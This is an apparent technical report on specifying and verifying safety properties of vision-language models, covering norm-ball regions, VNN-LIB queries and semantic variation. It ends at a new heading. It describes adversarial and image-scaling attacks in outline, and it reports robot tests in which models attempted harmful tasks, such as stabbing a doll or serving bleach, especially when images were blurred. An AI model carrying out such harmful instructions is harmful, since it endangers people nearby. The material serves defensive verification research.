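# Verifying safety properties of vision-language models: specifications for inputs that include images

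## What a safety specification says when the input includes an image

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input. Some return a number for how well the two match. Others write text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or an instruction to a robot or vehicle. People use these models to search photo collections, to get descriptions of documents and street scenes they cannot see, and to interpret images within larger systems.

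In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it meets a specification, which is a requirement precise enough to allow a proof. A safety specification for a vision-language model must define which images and texts it covers and what conditions the output must meet for those inputs. Both parts can be hard to define precisely, though not always in the same application.

### Two designs

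A computer stores an image as an array of numbers, with a height, a width and a set of colour values for each pixel. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) treats a vision-language model as a function of such an array and a text. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the array has 150,528 entries. If each entry can take 256 levels, there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible images, a number about 362,500 digits long. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a finite vocabulary. A pixel can therefore change by a very small amount, whereas a token can only be replaced by another token.

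One of the two main designs scores images against texts. Its best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million image and text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns the image into a vector, its embedding, and a text encoder turns the text into another vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

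cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. Each CLIP training batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs, and training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine for the true pairs and lower it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings within the batch.

The scores can also be used to classify images. Each class gets a caption, such as "An image of a truck", and the classifier picks the class whose caption scores highest. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) formally define the classifier as returning class k exactly when the cosine between the image's embedding and caption k's embedding is at least as large as the cosine for every other caption. This is convenient for verification because the caption embeddings are constants once the captions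 are fixed, and the decision only involves comparing one score per class.

The other main design generates text. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, CLIP's image encoder first turns the picture into a set of feature vectors. A matrix then maps each of these into the space where the language model keeps its word embeddings, so that the picture enters the language model as if it were a run of extra words. (Later versions use a small neural network in place of the matrix, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes.) From there the language model works as usual. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the picture, the question and the answer so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product:

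p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

The program that runs the model can take the most probable token at each step or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random sampling, the same image and question may produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on another, so a specification has to state which procedure it covers.

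### A driving assistant and a chat model

In one of the two examples used throughout this report, a model receives an image from a vehicle's front camera and answers the question "Must the vehicle stop?" with yes or no. If a road barrier stands close ahead, the only safe answer is yes. In tests reported in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA suggested driving ahead despite a road barrier dangerously close to the vehicle.

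The other example is a chat model that receives a harmful request with a picture attached. Its developers have trained it to refuse the request when it comes as text alone, and the property they want is that it still refuses whatever the picture contains. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulated 65 attack and vulnerability studies, of which 58 involved image or video inputs and 21 targeted safety training of this kind.

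The two examples are difficult in different places. For the driving assistant a safe output is trivial to recognise, since it is the word "yes", but somebody has to say which pictures call for it. For the chat model the pictures need no description at all, because the property covers every array of pixels. There the hard part is telling a harmful paragraph from a harmless one. (The division is not perfectly clean. "How do I make this?" is harmful or innocent depending on the picture.)

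### The general form

Write f for the model. Nearly every specification in this field is a version of one sentence:

For every image x′ and text t′ in region R, the output f(x′, t′) satisfies S.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the properties people had tried to verify, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) write a specification in the older notation of program verification: for all x and y, P(x) implies Q(x, y), where P is a condition on the input x and Q is a condition on the output y. Q can also depend on the input, and with images it often must. For example, if a model is asked whether the road is blocked, "yes" is correct when the image shows a barrier but not when it shows an empty road.

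The region R is the set of image and text pairs that the specification covers. It might contain a single photograph with slight changes to its pixels, every picture a camera could take in the rain, or all possible images. A larger region gives a stronger guarantee that is harder to prove, and past some point the guarantee becomes false or pointless. If R contains every possible pixel array, most of its images are coloured static. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that counterexamples to such broad properties often look nothing like the data the network will receive and so have little value. This objection is fair for the driving assistant, whose camera rarely produces static, but much less fair for the chat model, because a person who wants a harmful answer can choose to send static.

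The output condition S is the test an output must pass to count as safe. For a CLIP-style classifier, or a generator that must answer yes or no, S can be an inequality between two scores. For free text, S needs a judge, which is a program or another model that decides whether the answer passes.

That leaves the words "for every". They can stay, or a probability can replace them:

When (x′, t′) comes from a distribution D, f(x′, t′) satisfies S with probability at least p.

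This version also needs a distribution D, which fixes how often each kind of input occurs. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of a model whose responses to harm-eliciting prompts are safe with probability at least 0.99. They think such claims are the strongest anyone can realistically hope for with large deployed models. They argue that so large an input space is bound to contain isolated failures, and that a proof based on the model's internals needs its parameters, which companies do not release, and methods that scale much further than current ones.

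The argument is reasonable within limits, but the weaker claim still allows unsafe answers. A vehicle that consulted its assistant once a second, with a success rate of exactly 0.99, would get 36 unsafe answers an hour on average. An attacker would also search for inputs in the remaining one per cent rather than draw them at random from D.

### Verification, testing and attack

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. It returns yes or no depending on whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample. For a vision-language model, the counterexample is an image and text inside R for which the model's output violates S.

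Testing runs the model on a finite number of inputs and checks the results. An attack also tries particular inputs, but steers the search toward failure. Jain and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem: find the change to the input, within some limit, that does most to bring about an undesired output. In the terms used here, the limit on the change defines R and the undesired output is a violation of S, so the attacker is looking for a counterexample to the specification that the verifier is trying to prove.

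One counterexample refutes a "for every" claim, but a search that finds none proves nothing, however long it ran, because even a trillion inputs are a tiny fraction of a set whose size has 362,500 digits. The attack may also have been weak, and researchers have more than once credited a network with robustness that a better attack then disproved. For the probabilistic claim, a single failure is compatible with p = 0.99, and a run of successes does count as evidence, provided that the inputs were drawn independently from D. The result is then a statistical bound with its own chance of being wrong. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that such a bound is the most that testing can yield.

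A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it can always determine whether the property holds. Exact methods, which in effect examine all the ways a signal can pass through the network, are both sound and complete. But exact verification is NP-hard even for plain feed-forward networks, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with network size.

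Many tools therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. They compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce on R, and probably contains some that it cannot. Suppose that on R the assistant's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" actually lies between 0.2 and 1.1, so "yes", the safe answer, always wins. If the tool estimates that range as 0.05 to 1.4, it has proved the property. If it estimates −0.1 to 1.6, it has neither a proof nor a counterexample and should report "unknown", even though the property holds. Like a failed attack, an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier is not evidence of whether the property holds.

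### Writing the property as a search

The tools that do this work share a file format, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file (a query) lists conditions, and the tool decides whether any input meets all of them. To check a safety property, one therefore writes the conditions for a violation, namely that the input lies in R and the output violates S. If an input meets these conditions, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every input in R.

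Here is such a query for the driving assistant. The question is fixed, and the answer is reduced to two scores, numbered 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The photograph shows a barrier, and each pixel value can change by up to 0.01 within the region.

```
(declare-network assistant
  (declare-input image float32 [1,3,224,224])
  (declare-output score float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= image[0,0,0,0] 0.41))
(assert (<= image[0,0,0,0] 0.43))
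; ... two such lines for each of the other 150,527 values

(assert (>= score[0,0] score[0,1]))
```

The last line describes the failure, in which "no" scores at least as high as "yes". With more than two possible answers, the line would contain one such condition for each wrong answer, joined by "or".

The example uses version 2.0 of the format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the foundations of this version. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, and it had no official grammar, so different tools accepted different dialects. In version 2.0, a network can have several inputs, each with its own name, shape and number type. One of the paper's sample declarations takes an image of the size above and ten numbers of metadata, and a declaration for a model that reads an image and a sequence of tokens has the same structure. A query can also place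 conditions on values inside the network, such as an image embedding. It can refer to several networks, or to two copies of one, as a property like "these two pictures must get the same answer" requires.

The number types in version 2.0 address rounding. Deployed networks run on rounded arithmetic, but many verifiers reason as though the numbers were exact, so a proof about the exact network may fail for the one that actually runs. Version 2.0 allows such proofs only if whoever writes the query declares the values to be of type "real".

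Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how the field's annual contest handles this. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, which makes sense because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the region, so one tool could correctly prove the property over R while another correctly reported a violation just outside R. Since 2026, the input has to lie inside R, with no tolerance. If the output breaks the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation keeps its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

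Version 2.0 is being adopted more widely (every benchmark in the contest's main track was available in it), but the format still suits text generators poorly. The query above works because a yes-or-no answer can depend on a single pass through the network. A longer reply takes a new pass for each token, and every pass depends on the tokens already chosen. In principle, one could write this with linked copies of the network and conditions that range over the whole vocabulary. Even then, the conditions can only use arithmetic and comparisons between numbers, joined by "and" and "or", so they cannot directly state that a paragraph is dangerous.

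### No formula for a road barrier

The query doesn't mention a barrier either. A person saw one in the photograph and decided that "yes" was the safe answer. An engineer would like to verify something much broader, such as "for every image that shows a barrier close ahead, the answer is yes". Writing that down requires a formula that picks out the arrays of 150,528 numbers that show a barrier close ahead.

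Nobody has a formal specification that defines what an image shows in terms of its pixels. Seshia, Desai and colleagues conclude that for a task which mimics human perception, such a specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but only a few make sense, and no one can describe which. A definition of a pedestrian would have to cover all weather, camera angles and lighting. A formula that reliably determined whether an image contains pedestrians, and where, would itself be the perfect pedestrian detector that the engineers set out to build. Xie and colleagues make the same point about stop signs, arguing that if one could define them in pixels, there would have been no need for machine learning. These arguments don't prove that a specification is impossible, but its absence is to be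 expected, because engineers turn to trained networks precisely where they cannot write the rule down.

An alternative is to write the specification for the vehicle instead of the network. For an emergency braking system, Seshia, Desai and colleagues specify that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any object must exceed a set minimum. Distance is a physical quantity, so the rule doesn't need to describe what objects look like. But proving it requires a mathematical model of the road, the traffic and the camera, and the constraints that the group had derived from such rules for the network itself only showed where to look for counterexamples. This approach doesn't help with the chat model, which has no distance to measure.

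Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator to specify safety properties. The scene's settings in the simulator determine where a pedestrian is, so the property can refer to those settings instead of pixels. The guarantee then covers the images the simulator can generate.

Xie and colleagues use a second neural network to define what counts as a stop sign. They train a stop sign detector, g, and verify that if g detects a stop sign in the image, then the network being verified, f, outputs "decelerate". An existing verifier can check this property because g, like f, consists only of arithmetic operations. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP in a similar role. They average the embeddings of several captions about a concept, such as wheels, and measure how strongly an image shows that concept by the cosine between this average and the image's embedding. A specification can then require that any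 image a classifier labels "truck" score higher for wheels than for ears.

Both proposals make it possible to specify the broad property, but both rely on another trained model being correct. If the detector misses a sign, the specification is satisfied for that image whatever the vehicle does. Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that it does not make the same mistakes as the network being verified. By that standard, CLIP would be a poor choice for checking LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder.

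Most research on proofs uses a narrower specification. A person labels one photograph, and the specification covers only images whose pixel values are so close to the photograph's that nobody would label them differently. The query above is an example. It assumes that changing each pixel value by 0.01 cannot remove a barrier, so it needs no definition of a barrier, but it gives a guarantee about only one photograph at a time.

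## Input regions defined by pixel differences

A specification about the images close to one photograph needs a way to measure how far apart two images are. Most researchers use one of three distances, all of which treat an image as a list of numbers, without regard to which pixels are neighbours or what the pixels show.

### Three distances

Let x be a photograph and x′ a changed copy, each with 150,528 values scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full intensity. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L0 counts the values that differ:

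L∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

L0 = number of positions i where x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ

A norm ball contains every image whose distance from x is at most some radius, which papers on attacks call the budget. L0, which counts changed colour values, is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. Some papers count changed pixels instead, which can make the number up to three times smaller. For a vision-language model, the ball often constrains only the image. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, for example, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify an L2 ball around an image while the text stays fixed.

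An L∞ ball lets every value change at once, each by at most a small amount called the radius, or budget. The query for the driving assistant in the previous section described an L∞ ball of radius 0.01. Researchers usually give L∞ budgets in 255ths, because an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At a budget of 1/255, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. Even this small ball contains 3 to the power 150,528 images, a number about 71,800 digits long.

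An L0 ball lets a few values change by any amount, such as those covered by a sticker on a sign. An L2 ball limits the total change but not how it is spread across values. If all 150,528 values change by ε, the L2 distance is ε√150,528, or about 388ε, so an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 includes images at an L2 distance of up to about 12.2. The largest L∞ ball that fits inside an L2 ball of radius 1.6 has a radius of 1.6/388, or about 1/255. The same L2 ball still allows large changes in one spot. Two colour values can go from zero to full (a distance of 1.41), but three cannot (1.73), so a single black pixel can turn yellow (full red and green) but not white.

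| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.52 | 150,528 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| A 10 by 10 patch turns from black to white | 1 | 17.3 | 300 |
| A 3 by 3 spot changes by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.56 | 27 |
| Every value brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 | 150,528 |

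A guarantee for one of these balls may be of little use for another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing that were trained to be provably robust in L∞. For more than 99% of the test images, the researchers could not rule out errors by the same classifiers within an L2 ball, although attacks failed on many of these images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) objects to reporting robustness for only one norm and one budget. It recommends plotting the share of images that a model still classifies correctly against the size of the change, with a separate curve for each norm.

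The numbers are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. According to *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), visibility depends on the strength and extent of a change, so altering a few patches can disturb a picture less than adding noise to all of it. That claim favours the paper's own patch-based attack, but the table supports the general point. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 produces more than twice the L2 difference of painting a white square on it.

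### Where the region sits in the pipeline

Before an image reaches the network, the program decodes the file into pixels, may crop the picture or cut it into tiles, resizes the result, rounds the values to 8 bits and rescales them. A norm ball can be defined before or after any of these steps, and how much change a given radius allows in the image depends on where the ball is defined. For instance, if the last step divides every value by 0.25, a change of 0.01 before it becomes a change of 0.04 after it.

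A guarantee about resized images may not cover equally small changes to the original file, even when both are measured in the same units. Bicubic resizing, a common method, computes each new value as a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, some with negative weights. Halfway between two pixels in a row, the weights are −0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625 and −0.0625. Suppose all four neighbours in the original file are 0.50, so the new value is also 0.50, and a verifier has proved the property for every resized image whose pixel values are within 0.01 of this one's. A user uploads a file in which the four values are 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. No value in the file has changed by more than 0.01, but the resized value is now 0.5125, so the network receives an image outside the region the proof covers.

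The gap here is small and can be calculated. With these weights, a change can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 in each direction, or about 1.56 over both, so a radius of 0.01 after resizing guarantees a radius of 0.0064 on the file. Other resizing methods leave a much wider gap. If a program shrinks an 896 by 896 picture by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, an image-scaling attack can edit only those pixels, one-sixteenth of the file, and control the network's entire input.

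Some models split a large image into tiles and add a shrunken copy of the whole image, which increases the L2 distance that a given L∞ budget allows. With four tiles and one copy, each of 150,528 values, a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 27.2, compared with 12.2 for a single tile. Changing one pixel in the file can also change both a tile and the copy, so a guarantee for changes to a tile with the copy held fixed doesn't cover that edit.

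The cleanest solution is to define the region on the uploaded file and treat preprocessing as the first part of the model. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did the equivalent for an attack by rebuilding each model's preprocessing so that their limit on pixel changes applied to the raw pixels. They tested the results as 8-bit images at a fixed resolution, but did not require the changes to survive compression or rescaling. Their counterexamples therefore refute a property of the pixels that enter that pipeline, but may not work after a messaging app recompresses the image.

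Rounding matters for a similar reason. A ball of real-valued images includes pixel values, such as 0.4137, that an 8-bit file cannot store. A proof over the whole ball also covers the 8-bit images in it, but a counterexample may stop working when it is saved in 8 bits. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, dealt with this by saving each attacked image in 8 bits and rerunning the model on it.

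All these choices assume that someone can set pixels directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers often make this assumption without stating it. The assumption fits the chat model, whose user uploads a file. Someone attacking the driving assistant would more likely have to change the road or the barrier and rely on the camera to capture the change.

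### Does a small change keep the right answer?

The case for using a norm ball has three premises:

1. A person has correctly labelled the photograph x.
2. Every image within distance ε of x has the same right answer as x.
3. The model gives that answer for every image within distance ε of x.

If the original image is labelled correctly, the same label is right for every image in the ball around it, and the model gives that label throughout the ball, then the model is right throughout the ball. A verifier can prove that the model gives the same label throughout, but not that the label is right for every image, because that is a claim about human perception. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this use of the ball "label propagation", since it applies one human label to a vast number of images that nobody has looked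 at.

People often want the stronger conclusion that no change too slight for a person to notice or care about can mislead the model. This requires every such change to lie within distance ε, which is the converse of the second premise. Both the premise and its converse can fail.

The second premise fails when two images a small distance apart have different correct answers. A distant red traffic light might fill only 3 by 3 pixels of the driving assistant's image. If each of its color values differs from the background by 0.3, erasing the light changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.56. An L2 ball of radius 1.6 around the original image therefore contains both a picture with the red light and one without it. A model that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong about one of them.

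Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this premise in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* by asking 399 participants to label small images. For each norm, some participants saw the originals and others saw versions altered to mislead both people and a neural network. On handwritten digits, changing about 4.5% of the pixels cut people's accuracy from 95% to 3%. On 32 by 32 photographs, a change of 0.1 in L∞ cut accuracy from 91% to 36%, and a change of 6 in L2 cut it from 93% to 57%.

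These are large budgets by current standards. An L∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. The L2 distance of 6 is also large because it applies to an image with only 3,072 values. An equally strong change to every value of a 224 by 224 image would have an L2 distance of about 42, compared with 12.2 for a change of 8/255. The study shows that the premise fails at those radii. The study also notes that at smaller radii, people might be impossible to fool, but attacks on the network might not succeed either.

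Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a mathematically correct certificate can guarantee the wrong label when a pixel change within its limit alters what people see in the image. They tested a digit classifier proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them as different digits. On 100 automatically altered images, the classifier matched the original label 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

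That experiment used a budget of 0.4 on plain black-and-white digits. Nobody would choose so large a budget for photographs, but the problem occurs with them too. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They argue that the problem must arise in any collection of images with small objects, because covering a small object changes the image by only a small L2 distance.

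Two images can be far apart in pixel distance and still have the same right answer. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is subtle to a person but usually a large change in any of these norms. Suppose the vertical edge of a pale building runs the full height of a 224 by 224 RGB image, with values of 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes 672 values by 0.6 each. The L2 distance is then 15.6, and the L∞ distance is 0.6, far outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the original. Sharif and colleagues measured two photographs after slight rotations and shifts, and both were at least 15.8 from their originals in L2, where the maximum for images of that size is 55.4. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) found that wrinkle-like distortions, which also fall outside the usual small balls, mislead vision-language models.

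Robustness inside the ball does not reliably extend to images outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had withstood every attack within an L∞ distance of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, which left the digit legible, and the classifier failed on all the images.

Changing the radius cannot fix both failures. In the examples above, erasing the red light gives an L2 distance of 1.56 and shifting the building gives 15.6, so any L2 ball large enough to include the harmless shift also includes the erased light. L∞ has the same problem, with distances of 0.3 for the erasure and 0.6 for the shift. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes more generally that no single norm of this kind accounts for every aspect of how people judge similarity.

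A different distance might work better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with LPIPS, an existing measure that compares how two images activate a neural network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. But LPIPS depends on another trained model. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes invisible to people could often reverse which of two images such measures scored as more similar to a third.

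Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always place images with the same right answer closer together than images with different right answers, so anyone could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. For the driving assistant, such a distance would amount to the missing formula for a road barrier.

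### A minimum requirement

Gilmer and colleagues also objected on security grounds. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could harm only by using an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found none. For example, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

Defenders of norm balls usually call them a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model that is robust in a norm ball may still fail under realistic attacks, but they consider it almost certain that a model without that robustness will fail under them too. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general, so proofs have to start from something that a formula can state. Methods for norm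 balls also carry over to other changes. For example, a verifier can treat an interval of rotation angles as a one-dimensional ball, even though the rotated images don't form a norm ball in pixels.

The reply holds for small radii, because a model that fails under such small changes has a defect even if easier attacks exist. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of its range. Within that budget, Zhang and colleagues made a current open model, Qwen3-VL, mistake one object for another in 38% of image pairs. An attack counted as a success only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real object was.

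At large radii, requiring the same answer throughout the ball is wrong even as a minimum requirement. A digit classifier that satisfies this property at a radius of 0.4 has to misread some digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that even at radii below 0.1, classifiers trained for robustness did worse than undefended ones on digits altered to change their meaning. Mangal and colleagues answer that robustness and accuracy need not conflict in theory, provided that images with different right answers are at least 2ε apart and the right answer stays constant within ε of each image. But the second condition is the assumption in dispute, so the theorem applies only where the ball was already a sound choice.

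The argument is different for the chat model. It should refuse a harmful request whatever picture comes with it, so a larger radius gives a stronger guarantee. But the user chooses the picture. Even if a certificate shows that the system keeps refusing in a region around one photograph, an attacker can upload one outside that region. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that regions of this kind cannot capture every possible change.

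### Local and global properties

Mangal and colleagues call a classifier F ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The definition applies to one image and doesn't require F(x) to be correct. A driving assistant that always answered "yes" would be locally robust at every image, so a useful specification must also require the answer at x to be correct.

No useful model can be locally robust everywhere. Suppose a photograph of a road with a barrier is blended into one of the same road without it, in steps smaller than ε. A model that gets both photographs right must change its answer at some step, and it is not locally robust there. Engineers therefore require local robustness only at images they choose. In the verification contest, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, one task might combine a network, one image, a radius and a time limit, and a benchmark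 might contain 100 such images. Proving robustness at all 100 gives no formal guarantee about a photograph outside the balls around them. Even the next frame from a moving vehicle's camera will usually fall outside the ball around the last one, because the edges in the image have shifted.

Local proofs can still support a statistical claim about a distribution of images. Mangal and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of images for which the model is correct and a verifier has proved local robustness. They show that this share over a distribution D is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who changes images drawn from D by at most ε each. This result also assumes that the right answer stays the same under such changes. If 900 of 1,000 photographs drawn independently from D meet both conditions, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share over D is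 at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

A system can also run the verifier on each image as it arrives and decline to answer if the check fails. If the check passes and the attacker changed the image by no more than ε, the answer is the same as it would have been for the unaltered image. That answer can still be wrong, because the check can pass even when the model would have misread the unaltered image.

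## Input regions defined by changes in what the picture shows

A road barrier is still a barrier in rain, at dusk, or when the camera sits half a metre further left, but small norm balls leave out most such changes. To cover them, a specification has to define its region by what varies in the scene, such as the angle, the weather or the shape of an object. Researchers call this semantic variation. It is difficult to turn such a description into a set of inputs that a verifier can work with. A formula can define the set for rotations, and a trained image generator can do so for rain. The newest approach requires only a pair of phrases, but its guarantees are the hardest to connect to actual images.

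### Changes with a formula

Suppose a program rotates an image by an angle θ about its centre. The new pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre, takes its value from this point of the original:

(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ)

To rotate an image, a program computes each new pixel from the corresponding point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. A region might contain every image produced by rotating one original by between −5 and 5 degrees. The angle determines all 150,528 values in each of these images.

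A verifier has to track how pixel values change together. In the previous section's example, the vertical edge of a pale building separated values of 0.8 from values of 0.2. If the picture shifts sideways by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1, all 672 values along the edge rise together to 0.2 + 0.6s. A tool that records only the range of each value must consider every combination of 672 numbers between 0.2 and 0.8, including striped and jagged edges that no shift can produce. If the network gives a wrong output for one of those impossible images, the tool cannot complete the proof, even when the network handles every real shift correctly. Adding the equation that relates the pixel values to s to the constraints excludes the impossible images.

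Rotations are harder because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle θ. A corner pixel of a 224 by 224 image lies about 158 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of one degree moves it by about 2.8 pixels. As θ changes, the pixel's value follows a curve, with a kink wherever the source point passes into a new group of four pixels. A sound tool can enclose the curve between two straight lines and split the range of angles into smaller intervals where the lines are too far apart.

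One existing tool for this kind of region is DeepG, which Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, describe as certifying affine transformations, including rotations, shifts and changes of scale. They object that such methods cover only a small set of hand-designed transformations. Even a change of viewpoint is mostly beyond these methods. When a camera moves left, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones and uncover what was behind them, and rotating or shifting a flat photograph can't reproduce this. (A later section covers certificates for affine transformations that rely on random noise.)

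The correct answer must also stay the same throughout the region. This is a safe assumption when a barrier is rotated by five degrees, but not when a handwritten 6 is rotated by 180 degrees, because it becomes a 9.

Blur can also be written as a formula, in which each blurred value is a weighted average of its neighbours in the sharp image and a single number can set how far the averaging reaches. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes Robocurve's RoboSpoof tests, in which five current models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each controlled a real two-armed robot using images from three cameras. The models received instructions that they should have refused, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, or making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. They attempted the dangerous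 task in 81 of 300 trials with clear images and in 263 of 300 with blurred images. Under blur, Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task in 45% of trials, and the other four models did so in between 97% and 100%. Another neural network judged whether the models had attempted the task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up.

In 300 further trials, the researchers altered the camera images so that the dangerous objects looked harmless, for example by replacing the doll with an apple. Attempts rose to 291. A specification over images and texts cannot treat these attempts as violations, since the model received the same kind of input as it would for a real apple. Blur causes a milder version of this problem. Enough blur makes a doll and an apple look alike, so a specification that requires refusal for the blurred doll also requires it for the blurred apple. According to Antipov, the researchers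 recommend that robots stop when they lack information, even if the user insists. Robots that follow this rule will refuse some harmless tasks.

### Images from a generator

Nobody has a short formula for rain. An image generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and some generators can add rain to a scene when one of those numbers changes. Write G for the generator and w for its input. The property becomes:

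For every w in region W, the output f(G(w)) satisfies S.

G and f are both networks, so a verifier can treat them as a single network whose input has perhaps five entries instead of 150,528. With so few entries, it is practical to divide the region. Cutting each of five ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, and the verifier can try to prove the property for each box separately. However, the combined network is deeper than f alone, and the verifier's estimates become looser as they pass through the generator's layers.

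Suppose the first entry sets the distance to a barrier and the other four control the light, the weather and the surroundings. The driving assistant should then answer "yes" throughout the region where the distance is between 2 and 10 metres and the other entries take any value, so the region needs no separate labelling. This approach would also suit an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, because its sideways distance from the centre line and its heading largely determine which way it should turn, and both can be inputs to the generator. A simulator has the same advantage, as the first section described, but an ordinary simulator isn't a neural network that existing verifiers can analyse.

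In other generators, the individual inputs have no assigned meaning, and a change such as a different facial attribute corresponds to a direction in the input space, called the latent space. According to Yang and colleagues, ApproxLine and GCERT certify classifiers over such changes. Both build on an earlier method, ExactLine, which analyzes a network along a straight line of inputs. If the network contains only linear layers and ReLU units, which either pass a value through or output zero, its output along the line consists of straight segments. A program can find where each segment ends and solve for every point at which the predicted class changes.

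A straight line between two photographs is a crossfade, and its midpoint is a double exposure. If the line instead connects two inputs of a good image generator, the images generated along it show something intermediate, such as slightly heavier rain.

The guarantee depends on how accurately and completely the generator G draws the scenes that matter. If G receives a distance of 8 metres and draws an empty road, the specification requires "yes" for a picture where "no" is correct. If G never draws a barrier half hidden behind a parked van, the proof does not cover that situation. Five input numbers can also produce at most a five-dimensional set of images in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so practically every real photograph lies outside that set, if only because of noise in the camera's sensor. An engineer could add a small norm ball around each generated image and measure how many test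 photographs fall inside, but the result would be a statistic about those photographs and would not prove that the camera's other images are covered. Yang and colleagues make the more practical objection that training such a generator takes many images from the right domain that show the variation in question.

### Variations named in words

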